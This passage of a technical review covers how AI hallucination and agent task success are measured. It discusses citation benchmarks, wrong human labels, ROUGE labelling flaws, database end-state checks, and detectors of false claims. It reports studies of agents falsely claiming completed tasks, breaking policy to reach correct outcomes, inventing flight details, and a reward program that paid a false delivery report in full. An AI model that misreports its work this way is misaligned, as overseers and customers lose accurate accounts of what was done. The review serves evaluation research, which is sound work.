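| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited far more real papers, but the papers still didn't support about half of the claims it cited them for. A test that checked only whether the sources exist would have put its failure rate at 6.4% instead of 52.6%.

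Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model can therefore have the right title and abstract but still have to guess the details. Opus cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. This probably explains part of the gap between them, because encyclopedia pages are easier to read and check. A specialist might still prefer a citation to the original paper, but the hallucination rate does not account for this.

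### Why errors increase in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes because they take the whole conversation as input for each new answer. On research questions, models later repeated between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in their first answers. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, and Opus repeated 10 of 256.

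Repetition on that scale may not be the only cause. The model playing the user had instructions to ask specific follow-up questions, which may be harder to answer with a good source. Testing the same follow-up questions without the earlier answers would help separate the two explanations. In coding conversations, the rate fell over the three turns, apparently because the work moved from building a whole program to fixing one part of it, which gave the models fewer chances to invent functions.

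### Claims the judge never checks

The extraction step skips any claim without a citation, so a model that cites sources only for its safe statements would get a lower rate, although its readers would be worse off. On the ten answers that the students checked, the extractor missed none of the claims they had found, and it found seven valid ones that one or both had overlooked. But this shows only that it is good at finding claims with citations.

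Short, cautious answers have an advantage too. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling five claims from each answer keeps models comparable. It does stop long answers from dominating the total, but a model that makes only a few safe claims will still have a lower rate than one that attempts a full answer. LongFact's measure, F1@K, deals with this by also rewarding quantity. With S supported claims, N unsupported ones and a target of K supported claims, it combines two shares:

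precision P = S / (S + N), recall R = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 100, the target that *FactAlign* uses, an answer with 10 supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 0.18, while an answer with 80 supported and 20 unsupported claims scores 0.80. The second answer is more useful for many purposes, but its unsupported claims could mislead the reader, so the best measure depends on how much harm an error would do.

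### Sources that cannot be opened

When a website blocks the judge or fails to load, the judge records a technical problem instead of a hallucination, and the formula leaves the claim out. If 30 of 100 claims fail, 50 pass and 20 depend on pages the judge cannot open, the rate is 30/80, or 37.5%. The true share among all 100 claims could be from 30% to 50%. Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini with web search because their judge could not open the links it returned.

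The instructions for legal claims also list "page not found" as a technical problem, but a web address that a model has made up produces the same error. The judge is also supposed to search for the source by name, which should expose many made-up sources. Even so, evaluators should report the number of sources the judge could not open alongside the rate.

### Wrong sources and true claims

The judge passes a claim if the cited source supports it, even when the source is wrong. It would pass an accurate report of a retracted paper, or a quotation from a medical guideline that a newer edition has replaced. Catching the outdated guideline requires a separate check of whether the source is still in force, like the one Shah and colleagues tested.

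The judge can also reject true claims. In one case it rejected a citation to a physics education article because the model gave the pages as 637–644, while publisher records list 637–645. The citation was accepted in the human labeling. The judge was following its strict instructions, but a reader could still find the article easily despite the error.

In another case, a model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should guide struggling students with questions instead of solving problems for them. The model added sample questions for a physics class, such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge found the general idea in the book but not the questions, and rejected the claim. The OpenAI judge treated the questions as illustrations and accepted the claim, as the students had. In other cases the students disagreed about how closely a claim must follow its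 source, so some of these disputes have no clear answer.

A correct claim may also fail because the judge did not see the right page. The judge reads about 1,500 words of the text it retrieves, and a book is many times longer. One passage can be enough to show that a source supports a claim, but the judge would have to read the whole source to show that it doesn't.

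## When the human labels are themselves wrong

An evaluator who scores a judge against human labels counts every conflict as the judge's error. But the labeller may be wrong in some of these conflicts, as wrong entries in answer keys and the disagreements between HalluHard's two students suggest. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined such conflicts in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* for one task, which was to check a news summary against its source article. A summary that fails this check is unsupported by the article but may still be true.

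### Summaries checked against their articles

Atasoy and colleagues used two sets of summaries that people had already labelled:

| Set | Summaries | Labelled as hallucinated | Rule for passing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 | 18.4% | All three experts give it 5 out of 5 for consistency |
| QAGS-C | 235 | 51.9% | At least two of three annotators accept every sentence |

The rules differ in strictness. A single score of 4 fails a SummEval summary, while in QAGS-C two annotators can outvote a third.

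GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received each article and summary, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The prompt defined hallucination as information that the article does not support. The models had to give a reason and either copy the first unsupported passage exactly or answer "none". Any copied passage counted as a verdict of hallucination.

At least one of the two models contradicted the label on 41 QAGS-C summaries and 242 SummEval summaries. Two of the paper's authors reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242, using their own definitions of hallucination. At first neither saw the other's decisions, but both saw the original label, the models' reasons and the passages the models had marked. They then discussed their disagreements. If they still disagreed, they took a majority vote of the original label, the two models' labels and their own two labels.

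The table shows how often they sided with the model or models that contradicted the label. The counts here and below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Who contradicted the label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

The adjudicators overturned 100 of the 141 labels they reviewed. They upheld 72 of the models' 78 verdicts that a summary contained a hallucination, but only 28 of the 63 verdicts that it did not. Atasoy and colleagues give no separate figure for the passages the models marked. A model can be right that a summary contains a hallucination and still mark the wrong phrase, so the 72 upheld verdicts do not show how well the models locate errors.

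On QAGS-C, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. On SummEval, the paper estimates a rise from 88.7% to 91.0% for GPT-5 Mini and from 86.9% to 90.7% for Gemini. It says these estimates extend the results of the 100 reviewed conflicts to the other 142, but doing so with the counts above gives between 94% and 95% for GPT-5 Mini and about 97% for Gemini, which puts Gemini ahead. The reviewed conflicts were also the first 100, not a random sample, so the QAGS-C results are more dependable.

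### Cases that nobody reviewed

The adjudicators never looked at the 194 QAGS-C summaries on which the label and both models agreed. The paper treats those labels as correct.

Reviewing only the cases where a model contradicts the label favours the models. A single model's score can rise but never fall, because every overturned label turns an error into a correct answer. When two models are evaluated, one can lose points if the adjudicators side with the other, as GPT-5 Mini did on six QAGS-C summaries. But errors that the label shares with both models go undetected, and ten of them among the 194 would cancel GPT-5 Mini's entire gain.

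Reviewing a random sample of agreed cases would show whether ten is plausible. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes, includes such a review. Its authors checked all 530 cases on which two model judges disagreed and a random sample of 100 on which they agreed, and overturned the judges' shared verdict in 10 of the 100. That rate may not apply to summaries, where the agreement includes a human label.

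The sample also has to be large enough. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 163 disputed items from three benchmarks and 20 items on which two judges and the label agreed. Even if all 20 labels proved right, the true rate of label errors among agreed items could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Adjudicators who see the model's answer first

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz warns against showing people a judge's verdict before they have formed their own, because they tend to anchor on it and may simply approve it under time pressure. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call this the rubber-stamp effect in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They suggest adding deliberately wrong labels to the reviewers' work to see whether anyone objects.

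Dietz cites an experiment from *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). In its first part, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment from a supposed AI system, which was wrong in the third case. In that case, 66.2% of those who gave their own judgment before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

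Dietz overstates the result by saying that this sequence usually leads to blind agreement. Only 25 of the 150 endorsed the wrong assessment, and many more chose "medium". Judging first also did little to protect participants once they had seen the wrong assessment. Only 43.2% of those who judged first gave the right final verdict, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. An evaluator should therefore keep a record of each reviewer's first verdict.

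Showing annotators a model's suggestions can also inflate that model's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label conversation excerpts by theme. Those who saw a model's suggestions adopted many of them, and the model scored significantly higher against their labels than against labels made without suggestions. Identifying a theme is more open to interpretation than checking whether an article supports a claim, so the effect may be smaller for summaries.

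Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and marked passages can influence adjudicators. Hiding each adjudicator's decision from the other doesn't prevent this, because both read the same model output. In the 40 cases where both models found no hallucination, contrary to the human label, the adjudicators overruled the models 13 times. In the 44 cases where both models reported a hallucination, contrary to the label, the adjudicators accepted the models' finding 43 times. The marked passages may have persuaded them, or may just have made real errors easy to confirm. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group of adjudicators who worked without model output.

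A smaller problem is that two of the five votes on whether the models were right come from the models themselves. If the adjudicators remain split and both models oppose the label, the label loses by three votes to two. This could have affected at most 22 of the 141 cases, because the adjudicators agreed on the rest from the start.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided both problems by hiding the original and model labels from their two experts. The researchers compared the original labels of 640 examples from four datasets with the combined verdict of four models. The experts found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. In one example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled unsupported.

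These experts overturned about 46% of the disputed labels, compared with 71% in Atasoy and colleagues' study. The two studies used different texts, and Nahum and colleagues used older models, two of them small, so deference may explain only part of the gap. Their result still shows that label errors are common even when reviewers see no model output. Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and a small model trained for the task fell from second to eighth. But Nahum and colleagues did not review the agreed cases either.

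### Labels made by counting shared words

Many tests of hallucination detectors use a program to label the answers. The program often relies on ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference answer. If that sequence has L words, the answer has a words and the reference has r, the score is:

F = 2L / (a + r)

A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3 for word overlap with the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong. One question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". A model answers in 12 words that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The score is 2 / 13 ≈ 0.15, so the rule labels a correct answer a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words scores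 below 0.3. Another question asks how many episodes a television season had. The answer "23 episodes" scores 2 / 4 = 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so the rule accepts a wrong number.

Janiak and colleagues had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from three sets. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE and once with a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which also received the reference answer. Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge.

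The choice of labels also changed the detectors' measured performance. The table gives AUROC for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Perplexity measures how unlikely an answer's words were under the model's own probabilities, and Eigenscore compares the model's internal states across several sampled answers.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
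| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The paper's abstract gives perplexity's fall as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the new score. Dividing by the old score gives 31%. Either way, perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing, which scores 0.5. Mistral's results on this set are an extreme case. For Llama, semantic entropy's average over the three sets rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760. The gaps were also mostly smaller when the prompt included five example answers showing the expected format.

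### Answer length as a detector

When ROUGE supplied the labels, the length of Mistral's answer detected hallucinations better than every other detector in the table. ROUGE marks long answers as wrong, and some detectors give long answers high hallucination scores, so they agree with ROUGE for a reason unrelated to truth. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. Four repetitions raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

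Length still helps detect hallucinations under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tend to be longer. With examples in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Eigenscore scored 0.747 and 0.694, and semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732. Length therefore performs about as well as some complex detectors, though not as well as the best of them, and a new detector should at least outperform it.

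### How well the replacement judge was checked

*The Illusion of Progress* uses a model judge as its remedy, so its results depend on that judge's accuracy. Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The annotators, who were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the authors, followed published guidelines and agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.799). The counts below reproduce the paper's published scores.

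| Labelling method | Hallucinations caught, of 70 | Correct answers wrongly flagged, of 130 | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 67 | 100 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67 | 24 | 0.723 |

The judge is clearly better than ROUGE, but it still marked 18% of the correct answers as wrong. The sample is weighted towards disputed cases, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower. The sample also covers only one model and one question set, although the judge labelled the answers of two models on three sets.

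A judge's labels also depend on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual errors. One prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, and another asked whether the answer was factually correct. The reference for the *Pride and Prejudice* answer gives only the year, so "Jane Austen" would fail under the first prompt but pass under the second.

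With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator had accepted, for a kappa of 0.021. The factual prompt cut the false alarms to 40 and raised kappa to 0.619. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa barely changed, from 0.693 to 0.706. The GPT-5.4 results show that a strong model can still interpret an ambiguous instruction in an unintended way. Janiak and colleagues' prompt reduces this risk with a worked example in which a correct answer passes despite adding extra detail.

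### When a human label counts as ground truth

Human labels can serve as ground truth only if the labellers can do the task. In Nahum and colleagues' study, agreement among crowd workers with minimal screening was 0.07 on a scale like kappa's, barely above chance. Even after two rounds of training, the annotators for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) were about 77% accurate individually, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. The paper suggests that its long source texts made the work unusually hard.

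Labellers also need the full source and a written definition of the error they are looking for. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators had the article but no shared definition, so they may have overturned some labels because they applied a stricter standard, rather than because the original labeller missed an error. Asking labellers to mark the unsupported passage would make their labels easier to check. Dietz would have experts list the information that matters for each request and have a model search the outputs for it.

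Agreement between labellers is informative only if they judged independently. Nahum and colleagues' experts had an agreement score of 0.486 before they discussed their differences and 0.851 afterwards. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the second score is not independent evidence that they are right. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators initially agreed on 87.8% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. If each adjudicator marked hallucinations about as often as they appear in the final labels, kappa was only about 0.57 on both sets, even though the adjudicators had read the same model output.

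Finally, there should be a way to correct labels. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels of RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers based on supplied documents, with a refined version. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators had marked no hallucination. Many of the hallucinations added in the refined version are small errors in numbers or logic, which a reader can easily miss.

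A model can flag human labels that may be wrong, as long as people judge the flagged cases before seeing its verdict, as the annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did when labelling text by speaker. The cases sent to reviewers should also include a random sample of those where the model agreed with the human label. By these standards, the original QAGS-C labels need correcting, but the adjudicated labels can't yet serve as ground truth for scoring the two models whose reasons the adjudicators had read. The 200 human labels in *The Illusion of Progress* are good enough to reject ROUGE, but there are too few of them to show that the judge that replaced it is reliable.

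## Claims of completed tasks checked against the state of the system

An evaluator can check a summary against its source article, but has to check an agent's claim that it sent a refund against the end state, which is the condition of the database, files or accounts after the agent has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses end states to study false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but hasn't. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of it.

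Advani took recorded runs from two public benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld, counted the false successes, and tested whether model judges could detect them.

### How the two benchmarks check a task

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for an airline, an online shop and a telephone company. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a written policy, and uses tools that read and change a database. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run for the airline or the shop passes only if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer all the required information, such as a flight time.

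In telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, which operate a simulated phone. One function creates a fault, for example by switching on airplane mode, and the agent has to guide the customer through fixing it. Other functions test the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Whether the run passes depends only on these tests.

AppWorld gives agents nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks, and a program checks the final database against several hand-written conditions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The program checks which tables changed, whether earlier requests are intact, and whether each new request matches the share its recipient owes.

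### Comparing records before and after

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, make the comparison more complete. They run agents on working copies of four office services, such as Slack and Google Calendar. A program saves every table before and after the run, then lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or changed. For the online shop's $245 refund, the list might look like this:

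| Table | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | No refund for order 1041 | $245 to the customer's card | Row added |
| Orders | Order 1041: paid | Order 1041: refunded | Row changed |
| Orders | Order 1042: paid | Order 1042: cancelled | Row changed |

The task writer specifies the required changes, including the table, the values and the number of rows. Here, the writer would require exactly one new refund of $245 and one order marked as refunded. Any other change makes the task fail, unless it affects only fields the writer chose to ignore, such as timestamps. This run fails because the agent also cancelled order 1042. If the agent had said it sent the refund without sending it, the list of actual changes would be empty.

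In one of their runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely reported that it had collected research files in a "hub", a new feature of the file-storage service Box. Working without documentation, it had tried an older feature and received empty responses. When given the documentation, it created the hub and added the files.

AppWorld's checks are less complete. Abrich took correct runs of 48 tasks and repeated the last change in each. In six tasks this left a duplicate, such as a second payment request to the same coworker, and the run still passed. Counting the new records fixed the problem. The checks did reject all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out work or changed a value. Abrich designed these edits after reading the checking code, so the counts are not general error rates. But they suggest that AppWorld's checks are good at catching missing work, which matters most for detecting false success.

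### How often agents claimed success falsely

Advani's tau2-bench data cover 9,876 runs by eight model families. The last three columns are shares of the failed runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

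The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons before it answers, but Advani found that its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

The telecom figure may be low because a customer whose phone still has no signal can say so before the agent closes the case, whereas an airline customer cannot check the database. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data and has just 15 false successes.

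In AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their words. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail", and also excluded runs that ended without a status. Of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". According to the published counts, the two remaining designs reported success 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success reports were false. The models used, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, are old, and current agents may do much better.

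### Labels based on word patterns

For tau2-bench, a program searched the final message of each failed run for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set" signalled a completed action, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" signalled failure or a handover. A message with only completion phrases counted as a false success, and one with only failure or handover phrases counted as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither counted as unclear.

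Human annotators labelled 200 of these runs before seeing the program's labels, and agreed with those labels 91.5% of the time (kappa 0.86). The sample left out the 361 unclear runs. If all of those were false successes, the overall share would be 56% instead of 36%.

The patterns are crude. "Your request has been denied" counts as a claim of success unless the message also contains a failure phrase. The human check suggests that such mistakes are uncommon. A more serious problem, which the check doesn't address, is that the label requires only a failed run and a claim of a completed action, and the claimed action may not be the one that went wrong. Suppose an agent sends the $245 refund and confirms it, but forgets to mention a delivery date that the task requires. The run fails and is labeled "false success", although everything the agent said is true.

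Mistakes by the simulated customer can have the same effect, because an agent may do what the customer asks, report it truthfully, and still miss the required end state. Barres and colleagues found critical customer errors in 12% of retail conversations in the original version of the benchmark and 6% in telecom. In Advani's data, 22% of retail runs failed. If the customer made errors at a similar rate in those runs, those errors could have caused a good part of the failures. The airline and retail figures therefore probably include some truthful reports. Telecom tasks have fewer customer errors and no information requirement, which may explain part of the gap between domains.

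### Five judges on tau2-bench

Advani tested the judges on roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones. Each judge labeled the task "completed" or "not completed" and gave a confidence level. Advani converted these into a suspicion score, so "completed" with 90% confidence became 0.1 and "not completed" with 90% confidence became 0.9. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

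| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No final message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Tool results only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| With task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

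No judge scores above 0.65. With samples of this size, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the ranking of the judges means little, but none is close to reliable.

The bottom row is the most surprising, because the specification lists the actions the agent should have taken, and a judge could have compared that list with the tool calls. Only three of the five judges received the specification, and neither of the two reasoning models was among them. In the swapped-reference experiment, reasoning models followed a supplied answer key better than most, so they might have done better here too.

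### Confident words as evidence

Advani's explanation is that judges take a confident final message as proof of success. Three judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs with confident endings than to runs that ended with an admission of failure. This is weak support, since an admission of failure is good evidence that a run failed.

In a small experiment that tested the explanation more directly, GPT-4o rewrote the final messages of 50 honest failures to claim success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, each changed its verdict in 11 of the 45 runs that had contained explicit admissions of failure. So confident wording does mislead judges, but only in a minority of these cases. Removing the final message also helped less than the explanation predicts, raising Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.640 and slightly lowering DeepSeek-R1's. The judges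 probably also had trouble working out the required end state and following each change through a long record.

### A different comparison on AppWorld

Advani gave three judges 100 false successes and 100 honest failures from AppWorld. The judges saw only the list of calls that an agent had made to the apps, with no final message. GPT-4o got the best score, 0.537, when reminded that calls which only read data cannot complete a task that requires a change. Sonnet's score fell from 0.368 to 0.274 as it received more instructions. Advani concludes that the judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion.

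These scores cannot be compared with the tau2-bench scores because all 200 runs had failed, so the right verdict was always "not completed". A judge that gave this verdict with equal confidence each time would have been right about every run, yet its AUROC would have been 0.5. A score of 0.54 therefore does not show that judges missed the failures. Scores well below 0.5 do mean that a judge tended to rate honest failures as less likely to have been completed than false successes. The judges also had little information, since they did not see what the calls returned and one prompt left out the task.

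### Simple classifiers trained on the labels

Advani also trained simple text classifiers, which count words and pairs of words, give more weight to rare ones, and learn from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. On tasks not in the training data, one such classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and, using the names of calls instead of words, 0.95 on AppWorld. A much larger neural network did no better.

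The classifiers learned from thousands of ground-truth labels, while the judges had none, so the comparison does not show that word counts are better than a language model for evaluating evidence. The classifiers can also exploit patterns unrelated to truth. Telecom tasks make up 44% of the successful tau2-bench runs but only 2% of the false successes, so a program that only recognized telecom tasks would score about 0.71. A classifier scored 0.834 on the judges' test set, which was more balanced, so this shortcut cannot fully explain its performance if the test runs were kept out of its training.

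Performance in a new domain is a better guide to what an operator could expect. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged 0.66 to 0.70, only slightly above the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier improved to 0.79 to 0.83. An operator would still need end-state checks to produce those labels.

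The AppWorld classifier separates false successes from honest failures, so in effect it predicts whether a failed agent wrote "success" or "fail". An operator can read that field directly. The classifier's score of 0.95 does not measure how well it solves the harder problem of finding the false reports among those that say "success".

Advani also reports that if staff reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, the tau2-bench classifier would find 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. The two figures appear to come from test sets with very different mixes. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are false successes, and the overall share in a test set follows from the published figures:

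share of false successes = precision × share flagged / share found

This gives a false-success rate of 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier's runs and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them. The classifier's advantage is therefore smaller than the difference between finding 72% and 13% of false successes. It still looks better, because half of its flags were right in a set where false successes were rare, while the judge's flags were only slightly better than random choice.

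All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better. However, Abrich cites a 2026 test by Lù and colleagues, *AgentHorizon*, which included 232 runs in which an agent caused a harmful side effect. GPT-5.5 identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of them, and no other judge in the test did better on these runs. A judge can notice a failure without identifying its type, so GPT-5.5 may have noticed more than 24.1% of the failures.

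### Right outcomes reached by breaking the rules

An end-state check passes an agent that refunds the right amount without first verifying the customer's identity. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success. They ran three agents on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts with the policy and the correct solution in front of it. The judge checked whether the agent:

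- obeyed the policy and described it correctly
- reported data accurately
- made the calls that it claimed to have made
- respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions

A single violation made a success corrupt. The last column is the share of successful runs that were corrupt.

| Agent | Domain | Success rate | Success without violations | Corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
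| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral beat Kimi on retail tasks when scored by end state alone, but fell behind once violations also counted. Its most common fault in the airline tasks was misreporting data, for example by inventing flight details or miscalculating refunds.

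Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt and confirmed about 95% of them. They did not do the same review for the runs it had passed, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. The rule is also strict, since a slightly wrong description of a fee counts as much as an unauthorized refund. A few false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable".

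Some corrupt successes contain false claims about actions. GPT-5 sometimes promised to act once the customer confirmed but then never made the tool call. Mismatches between its words and its actions made up 19% of its airline violations. Advani's method cannot find these cases because it looks for false claims only in runs that failed.

### A false report that earned full reward

Developers also use end-state checks to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a false report did not affect the score. The task was to deliver audio clips by an authorized route and report the delivery status accurately. A coding agent had written both the task and the scoring program.

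In two attempts, the model under training tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the delivery. The model apologized and reported the failure in one attempt, but in the other it claimed to have delivered the clips. Both times it later obtained permission, delivered the clips properly and earned full reward. The program checked the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the final state, but not the messages, so training on these scores would not favor the truthful reply.

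This is a single example, so it does not indicate how common the problem is. Huang and colleagues also describe an improved scoring program for a different task, in which the model had to archive files before deleting them. The program checks the order of actions as well as the final state, so it can reject a deletion that came too early. It would not catch a false message about the audio clips. Catching that requires comparing the agent's message with its log, as other researchers have done to count overclaims.

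### Checking a call before it runs

Some errors can be detected before they affect the end state. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) studies coding agents that refer to files, packages or functions that don't exist. This is the same kind of hallucination as clicking a "Submit" button on a page that has none. Of 4,398 recorded runs, 44% contained at least one such reference. When the agents recovered, they typically needed three more steps.

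StateMirror intercepts each call an agent makes and determines what must be true for the call to succeed. For example, an agent writes a Python script that imports "DVC" from the package "dvc", which works only if the package exists and contains an item with that name. StateMirror checks the project's files, finds the package but no such item, and warns the agent before the script runs. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model, and lets a call through when it cannot determine whether a condition is met.

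Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 calls that people had labelled, and compared it with three recent models acting as judges.

| Method | Hallucinated calls caught, of 1,401 | Other calls wrongly flagged, of 1,107 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1,011 | 64 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 749 | 330 | 0.604 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 759 | 427 | 0.587 |
| Kimi K3 | 624 | 185 | 0.565 |

StateMirror's precision was 0.940, and it caught 72% of the hallucinated calls. F1, which combines these two figures, is a poor measure of the judges because flagging every call would score 0.72, higher than any of the three. The counts are clearer, and StateMirror has the best result in both columns. Its advantage comes largely from access to the facts, since it could look up each file while the judges read a summary of the project. StateMirror took 1.5 milliseconds to check a typical call, and each judge took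 more than 14 seconds.

In live use on 79 tasks, the warnings cut the agents' working time by 15.8% without reducing the number of tasks they solved. Most of the calls that StateMirror missed depended on assumptions it failed to extract from the code or command. It also checks only whether a call can run, not whether the call is the right one. A similar tool for the online shop could stop a refund for an order number that does not exist, but it would allow a refund for the wrong customer's order.

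## Agents' reports checked against the log of what they did

An end-state check can expose a false success only if the task was supposed to change something. Reading files doesn't change them, so a folder looks the same whether an agent opened every file in it or none. The evidence is in the tool-call log, which records, in order, the agent's commands and the results it received. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues used such logs to count overclaims, which are final reports of work that the log shows the agent did not do. Their test, OverclaimBench, came out in September 2026.

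### Five folders to review

In each of the five tasks, an agent receives a folder of files and a prompt to write a one-page brief and report how it scoped its review. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of a company's infrastructure (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and plan a software team's next work period from its backlog (519).

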